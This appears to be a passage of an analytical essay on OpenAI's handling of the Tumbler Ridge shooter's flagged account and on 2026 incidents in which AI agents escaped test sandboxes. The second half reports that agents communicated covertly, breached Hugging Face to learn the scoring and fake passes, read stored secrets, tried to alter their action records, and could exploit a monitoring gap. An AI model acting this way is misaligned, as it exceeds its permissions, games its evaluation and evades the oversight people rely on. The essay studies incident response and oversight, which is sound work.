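The same conversations were enough for a ban but not for a referral to the police. Different thresholds for the two actions are reasonable, because a mistaken referral can do much more harm than a mistaken ban.

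| | Ban | Referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When action was due | The user had violated the usage policy | There was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others |
| Who could act | OpenAI | OpenAI by reporting the user, then the police |
| What it could achieve | Close one account | Lead to a home visit, a mental health assessment or a check on access to guns |
| Harm if mistaken | A harmless user loses an account | Police investigate a harmless person |
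| OpenAI's decision in June 2025 | Act | Don't act |

OpenAI's staff had no way of knowing in June that the attack was about eight months away. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring with the shooter, and allege that the two discussed preparations from November 2025. The staff may therefore have been right in June that no attack was imminent.

But whether a risk has to be imminent before a company reports it should depend on what the police are being asked to do. Sending officers to stop an attack tonight requires evidence that one is about to happen. Assessing a troubled teenager, or reconsidering whether there should be guns in the home, can take weeks. If a company reports a user only when an attack is imminent, the police may have no time for these slower measures.

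### What each action could have achieved

After OpenAI banned the account, the user carried on with another. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's monitoring ever flagged that account. Vennavally-Rao reports that a journalist asked and got no answer. If it was flagged, OpenAI had another chance to make a referral. Otherwise, the ban had made OpenAI lose track of a user it already considered a concern.

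According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers say that the user went from sending about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. So even someone who read every message carefully might not have identified the target. But police can assess someone without knowing whom they might attack.

Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have done with the information. They already knew a good deal about the shooter. According to CJDC-TV, police had visited the home and had confiscated guns there and later returned them, and the shooter had been detained under the Mental Health Act.

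A report from OpenAI could have been most useful in the decision about whether to return the guns. A relative said that police returned them about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral made in June would have had months to reach whoever decided. But it is disputed whether the shooter used any of these guns. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun* reports that a defence filing in the US conspiracy case claims police returned a gun that the shooter later used, but no court has tested this claim.

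A referral to the police could therefore plausibly have prevented the attack, though how likely it was to do so is unknown. The ban could do little more than make ChatGPT briefly harder to use.

### The case for a high threshold

People tell chatbots things they would not say in public, and most people who write about violence never hurt anyone. They may be writing a novel, venting, or describing thoughts that frighten them. If they expect a company to pass their messages to the police, some will stop sending them, including people who might have sought help after a good answer.

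Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold for reporting users to police would encourage companies to watch them more closely and could expose harmless people to police investigations "or worse". Geist, a Canadian law professor, also doubts that a reporting duty would stop at chatbots. Technology companies carry text messages and emails and store documents, so the same standard could apply to almost everything people write.

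Police contact can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. In Hartford, Connecticut, in February 2026, a man phoned the police to say he was in crisis and was going to harm himself. Within 30 seconds of arriving, an officer shot the man as he kept approaching with a knife, and the man later died. Few police visits end in such deaths, but anyone writing a rule that sends officers to thousands of homes has to take them into account.

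The police also have limited time, and too many needless referrals could cause alert fatigue among officers.

### The case for a lower one

A threshold that requires evidence of a plan relies on people who intend violence describing their plans to a chatbot. OpenAI no longer assumes that they will do so. O'Leary writes that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means or timing of an attack.

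The company also sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI could read the conversations but presumably didn't know about the police visits or the confiscated guns, and the police didn't know about the conversations. Neither set of evidence may have been alarming enough alone, but together they might have justified action, like the two independent flags in the disease example. Someone has to see both, and a referral is one way to make that happen.

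Some of the privacy objection also depends on what users have already agreed to. According to Tom's Hardware, British Columbia points out that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy allowed OpenAI to call the police but did not require it to. Users who have never read the policy may still feel betrayed, so British Columbia's point answers the legal objection better than the practical one.

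CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. It describes reported talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police. This could make a lower threshold for an initial referral more acceptable, since a mistaken referral would lead to an expert review instead of a police visit. However, more people would still see private conversations.

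### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 of the banned users will attempt a serious attack. Under a strict rule, the company refers users to the police only if they describe a specific, imminent plan. Under a looser rule, it also refers users who seem dangerous but mention no plan. Police visit everyone the company refers, and each visit to a future attacker has a one-in-five chance of preventing the attack. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

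| Policy | Accounts referred | Future attackers visited | Needless visits | Attacks prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rule | 100 | 3 | 97 | 0.6 |
| Looser rule | 4,000 | 8 | 3,992 | 1.6 |
| Looser rule with a records check | 4,000 | 7 | 292 | 1.4 |

Moving from the strict rule to the looser one adds 3,900 referrals a year. Five of them, or one in 780, concern a future attacker, and the other 3,895 lead to needless visits. The change prevents one more attack a year. If one needless visit in 2,000 ended in a death, the added visits would cause about two deaths a year, so the looser rule would save lives overall only if the attack it prevented would have killed more than two people.

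In the last row, the police still visit everyone who described a plan, but they first check their own records on the other 3,900 people and visit only those with, say, a recent crisis and guns at home. Suppose four of the five attackers and 5% of the rest meet those criteria. The check then preserves most of the benefit of the looser rule and avoids about 3,700 needless visits. Police would still receive the private conversations of nearly 4,000 people, almost all of whom are harmless.

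The result depends heavily on how well the records check identifies attackers. Four out of five is a generous guess, and it is easier to believe because the police in Tumbler Ridge did hold such records. If the police had no records on most attackers, the check would screen out most attackers along with the harmless users.

### Judging the threshold afterwards

Everyone now knows that the user became a killer, but in June 2025 the reviewers had to decide on an account that probably resembled many others. A fair comparison of thresholds for calling the police would apply each one to all of those accounts, including the ones whose owners harmed no one, rather than check only whether it would have caught this user.

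The available evidence makes it harder to decide where to set the threshold for police referrals. An attack by someone who was flagged but not referred makes international news, while a needless police visit that frightens a teenager usually doesn't. People who learn about referrals only from the news therefore see the harm of a high threshold and almost none of the harm of a low one.

Geist accepts that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. That standard protects staff from blame for bad luck, but the rule itself should still be open to criticism. It may have been a poor rule even on the evidence available in June 2025, when anyone could have objected that dangerous people do not always announce their plans.

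A company could test its rule by giving independent experts a sample of old flagged accounts without saying what became of the users. If the experts would have referred many accounts that the company did not, the threshold is probably too high, or the company is applying it too strictly. Geist proposes that companies disclose their standards for escalating cases and publish yearly totals of disclosures to the authorities. The totals would show how many people a rule affects, but not how many attacks it prevents.

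### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter is dated February 26, 2026, two days after federal ministers met with OpenAI and questioned it about the case. She writes that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that the company has made its criteria more flexible. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today.

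The company also promised to:

- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- improve its detection of banned users who return
- reassess periodically the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence
- direct users in distress to local sources of help.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting on February 10, it had already concluded that the old threshold was too strict.

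In that case, OpenAI could also have rechecked the accounts it had already reviewed, since some might have met the new criteria. Rechecking the accounts banned in 2025 might have led to a referral before the shooting. OpenAI hasn't said whether it rechecked them.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI for such a review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said OpenAI would do so and report cases that met the new standard, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

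### What Canadian authorities wanted

The Logic reports that federal ministers told OpenAI they would legislate through planned bills on privacy and online harms if the company did not change its protocols quickly. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

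The RCMP said in a March filing seeking data from the shooter's accounts that it was not investigating the company itself at the time, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

In June, British Columbia's privacy commissioner began a separate investigation into how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that in September the commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and that OpenAI asked a court to review the order. One public body therefore wants to know how OpenAI handles users' private information, while others wanted the company to pass more of that information to the police.

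### The lawsuits

Lawyers for seven people affected by the shooting filed the first California lawsuits in April, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued in early September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

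On September 21, British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. They allege negligence, a defective product, and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want damages, including the cost of a new school, and a court order requiring safety changes. Altman had already apologised for not alerting the police, but an apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

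Infobae reports that in a November filing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that California's duty to protect third parties, which the plaintiffs invoke, applies to licensed psychotherapists and not to OpenAI or ChatGPT. They also argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. OpenAI has separately asked for the case to be heard in British Columbia, and the judge scheduled a hearing on that request for December 17.

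The provincial government changed hands in November. Sharma, the departing attorney general, asked the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

On December 3, the judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, with narrow redactions that covered material such as instructions for making weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law among its reasons for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked the court to seal the logs. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* dates the release to December 8. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI should have called the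 police, but the logs may help outsiders assess how its staff applied the threshold.

If the plaintiffs win on the duty to warn, AI companies will have a strong reason to refer more users to the police. A missed attacker could lead to dozens of lawsuits, while someone who receives a needless police visit may never learn which company reported them. Companies might then set the threshold for referral too low, because they would be liable for missed attacks while other people would bear most of the harm from false referrals. Without this liability, companies have an incentive to set the threshold too high, since victims bear most of the harm when a company stays silent. A law that sets the threshold could avoid both problems, but legislators would need data on referrals and their results that companies have so far had little obligation to publish.

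## From warning to response in the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case had to decide what to do about a user. In the summer of 2026, the company's staff faced a similar decision about whether to stop its own AI agents when security monitors raised alarms during tests.

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They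 seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fake a pass.

### Four intervals

A developer can lose time in four intervals after such an event. Time to detection runs from the event until a monitor flags a problem or a staff member notices one. The other three intervals start at detection. Time to understanding ends when staff know what happened and whom it affected, time to containment ends when the activity can't continue, and time to notification ends when the developer tells the affected organisation. These three can end in any order. For example, a developer can stop a run before anyone understands what the agents did in it.

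| | Takeover of an internal OpenAI server | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to an Australian Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event began | June 26 | July 11 | June 19 |
| Detection | June 27 | July 19 | By August 12 |
| Understanding | July 5 | July 20 | By September 10 |
| Containment | July 5 | July 20 | September 15 |
| Notification | July 6 | July 20 | September 10 |
| Time to detection | 1 day | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
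| Time to understanding | 8 days | 1 day | Unclear |
| Time to containment | 8 days | 1 day | At least 34 days |
| Time to notification | 9 days | 1 day | At least 29 days |

The server in the first column supplied software packages to agents, and OpenAI notified the developer of the server's software. The Medicare dates are in Australian time (the access took place on June 18 in the United States), and containment in that case means the government took the portal offline.

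The dates in the first two columns come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. METR's researchers examined what the agents did, but OpenAI's investigation and repairs were outside their scope, so there is much less independent evidence about the company's response than about the attack.

### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to act before July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent passing messages through the package server and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security monitor flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

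One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so many alarms about them will be harmless. Which machine they attack matters more. An agent has gone outside its test if it leaves its assigned target and interferes with a server used by other tests, and the responders already had evidence of such interference.

Stopping the run would have delayed an internal test and affected no customers. Suppose, using an invented ratio for illustration, that a serious breach would do 100 times as much harm as the delay. Stopping would then be justified if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing a breach. The staff may have thought the agents could get no further, but it is hard to see how they could have been 99% sure of that.

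On July 4, the package server failed under the agents' traffic, which led to another alert the next day. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

One team saw the agents' message board in May, and responders identified it on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered. This was a failure of escalation that a more sensitive monitor would not have fixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

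Other signals went unread until it was too late. When OpenAI later reviewed records of the attacking model's training, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work rather than on research runs like these.

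The tasks that agents discussed on the message board were another clue. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat, with no need for an alarm or response team. However, METR notes that it can be difficult to tell whether a task is impossible or just very hard.

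### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company made it public on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

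The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried to use to analyse the attack refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, was about new activity inside its own systems. It came early enough for responders to prevent much of what followed, but they did not begin stopping ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as access credentials), took control of a host machine and created an administrator account.

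On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they realized they were probably investigating the same incident. Telling Hugging Face early helped OpenAI understand what had happened. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

OpenAI has since set a time limit for such decisions. Its expanded monitoring software is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The people who receive the page can end the experiment themselves.

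If this rule had covered the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the activity by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. They would also have needed to know what to pause, and OpenAI did not connect the alert to ExploitGym until later. The company is building tools that can halt every run of a given type.

The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as Anthropic's rule did for Claude Opus 4. How well it works will depend on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI's report doesn't include. If severe alerts are frequent and usually harmless, staff may form a habit of declaring them false before the half hour is up.

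The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, when the people with the most authority may be hardest to reach. Hugging Face, which the agents also attacked over a weekend, has changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after learning what to look for, and the June 27 decision shows that an alert doesn't guarantee action. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production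 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### A month between knowing and telling

In the Medicare case, detection and notification were the slow steps. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for a test when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public statistics and read internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

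OpenAI found this incident through a review of past tests and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, rather than through an alarm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released by the Australian government, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10.

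OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia did not need all the facts to start checking its logs or take a statistics portal offline. It also still had to spend several days confirming the flaw itself after OpenAI's month of checking.

There is a case for some checking before notification, because many mistaken warnings could have wasted a lot of time at the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI eventually informed about its agents' activity. A short first message marked as preliminary would have avoided most of this problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company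 had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI caused further delay by emailing the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day, and nobody saw the email for nearly 36 hours. The portal went offline on September 15. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until September 19, nine days after the email, partly because officials had initially rated its impact as low.

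Even so, Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the access without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's own monitoring had evidently not led anyone to the problem in nearly three months.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Google

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported such incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an agent incident from May. The public therefore learned of the earliest events at both companies at least three months after they happened, compared with 10 days for the Hugging Face attack and about three months for the Medicare portal.

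These totals don't separate the time taken to find a breach from the time taken to disclose it. A company that finds a breach on the first day and stays silent for three months needs a rule about notification, while one that takes three months to find it and discloses it the next day needs better monitoring.

Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare the companies. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that you can't calculate failure rates from incident reports without knowing how much the systems were used. The count also depends on how hard a company looks. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is mildly reassuring,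 but how much so depends on how thoroughly it searched.

### How much to stop

OpenAI's responses in 2026 ranged from ending a single test to pausing the training of its most capable models.

| Response | Evidence behind it | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop ExploitGym, July 19–20 | Unexplained activity traced to the test | Still disabled at the time of the August report |
| Shut down the attacking research model and related models, July 23–25 | Records showing that it drove most of the attack | Copies locked away, with any return to use decided case by case |
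| Restrict internal work with GPT-6 Astra, August 7 | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Work continued under stricter security |
| Pause frontier training, August | A model's escape from its test environment | Largest training run went ahead from August 28 |
| Pause training of the most capable models, September | Another model's limited internet access on September 20 | Training resumed on October 1 |

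Staff need little evidence to stop one run, because stopping it does little harm and they can start it again. Unusual activity is enough, even if nobody can explain it yet. To shut down a model, they need some reason to think it would behave the same way in other runs. OpenAI had such a reason by July 23, because its records connected the research model with most of the attack.

Pausing all frontier training makes sense when many runs share the same weakness. In September, the model got online because of a configuration error. Stopping the affected run dealt with that model, but other runs could have had the same error or a similar one. It was at least the third time in five months that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause also shifted resources towards safety.

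Some responses fall between stopping one run and stopping all training. For example, a developer could pause internal use of a model built for long tasks until it has a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions. Each step may look harmless, such as writing a short note on a shared server, even when several thousand steps together amount to an attack. The developer can decide when to end the pause by testing whether the monitor catches known bad sequences.

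OpenAI plans to decide more of this in advance. It is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a set response to each level of severity. For training runs, the levels distinguish problems that need immediate containment from those that can be fixed during the run or before the next one. The company is also specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

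A response can also be less complete than it seems. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the attacking model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still in light use.

### What would justify resuming

The restart on July 7 shows how a developer can resume too early. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents were known to have used, and its engineers could see that those routes no longer worked, but this was weak evidence that the agents had no other route. Agents were back on the internet early on July 8.

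Before the October restart, OpenAI ran a better test by moving training into an environment without internet access and setting teams of its own agents to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the agents found, including escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, the same kinds of failure as in July. The company says it fixed the flaws before resuming training.

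To justify resuming, such a test should end with a long series of failed escape attempts after the last repair. When n independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 failures, that chance could still be as high as 1%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. With 30,000 agents, a 1% chance each would mean about 300 escapes. To show that the expected number of escapes is below one, OpenAI would need about 90,000 consecutive failed attempts.

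Even that figure assumes that each agent works alone, and in July the agents shared what they had learned. A developer would therefore want to test groups of cooperating agents and have enough monitoring to keep one escape from becoming an attack. Evidence about a system may also stop being valid once its model, tools or permissions change, as Pan and colleagues argue, so a containment test passed in October is weaker evidence about a stronger model trained in the spring.

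The September pause ended on October 1, 11 days after the incident that prompted it. OpenAI alone decided to resume training and announced this on October 23, so outsiders had no chance to question the evidence first. The short pause may have been justified, since the company had already spent the summer strengthening its defences.

### Deadlines for reporting

Some laws now limit how long a developer may wait before reporting a serious incident to the authorities. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

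| Law | Incident | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

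These laws probably would not have required a report on the Medicare access. The EU's definition covers harm that has already happened, such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

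The Hugging Face attack comes closer to that exception, though lawyers could disagree about whether it qualifies. METR found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking ability rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers.

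The alerts of June 27 and July 5 would almost certainly have fallen outside both laws because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this. A regulator who had heard in early July that agents had taken over a server during a hacking test could at least have asked why the tests were resuming two days later. But if every odd event counted as a near miss, regulators would soon suffer from alert fatigue, as hospital staff do.

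Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Any employee who notices something, as the OpenAI team did when it saw the message board in May, should therefore be able to escalate it.

A report written quickly will usually be incomplete. METR has proposed that independent investigators examine the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

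Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If Australia had required developers to tell affected organisations within 15 days of detecting an incident, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before detection, when OpenAI had the records of the access but had not yet looked at them.
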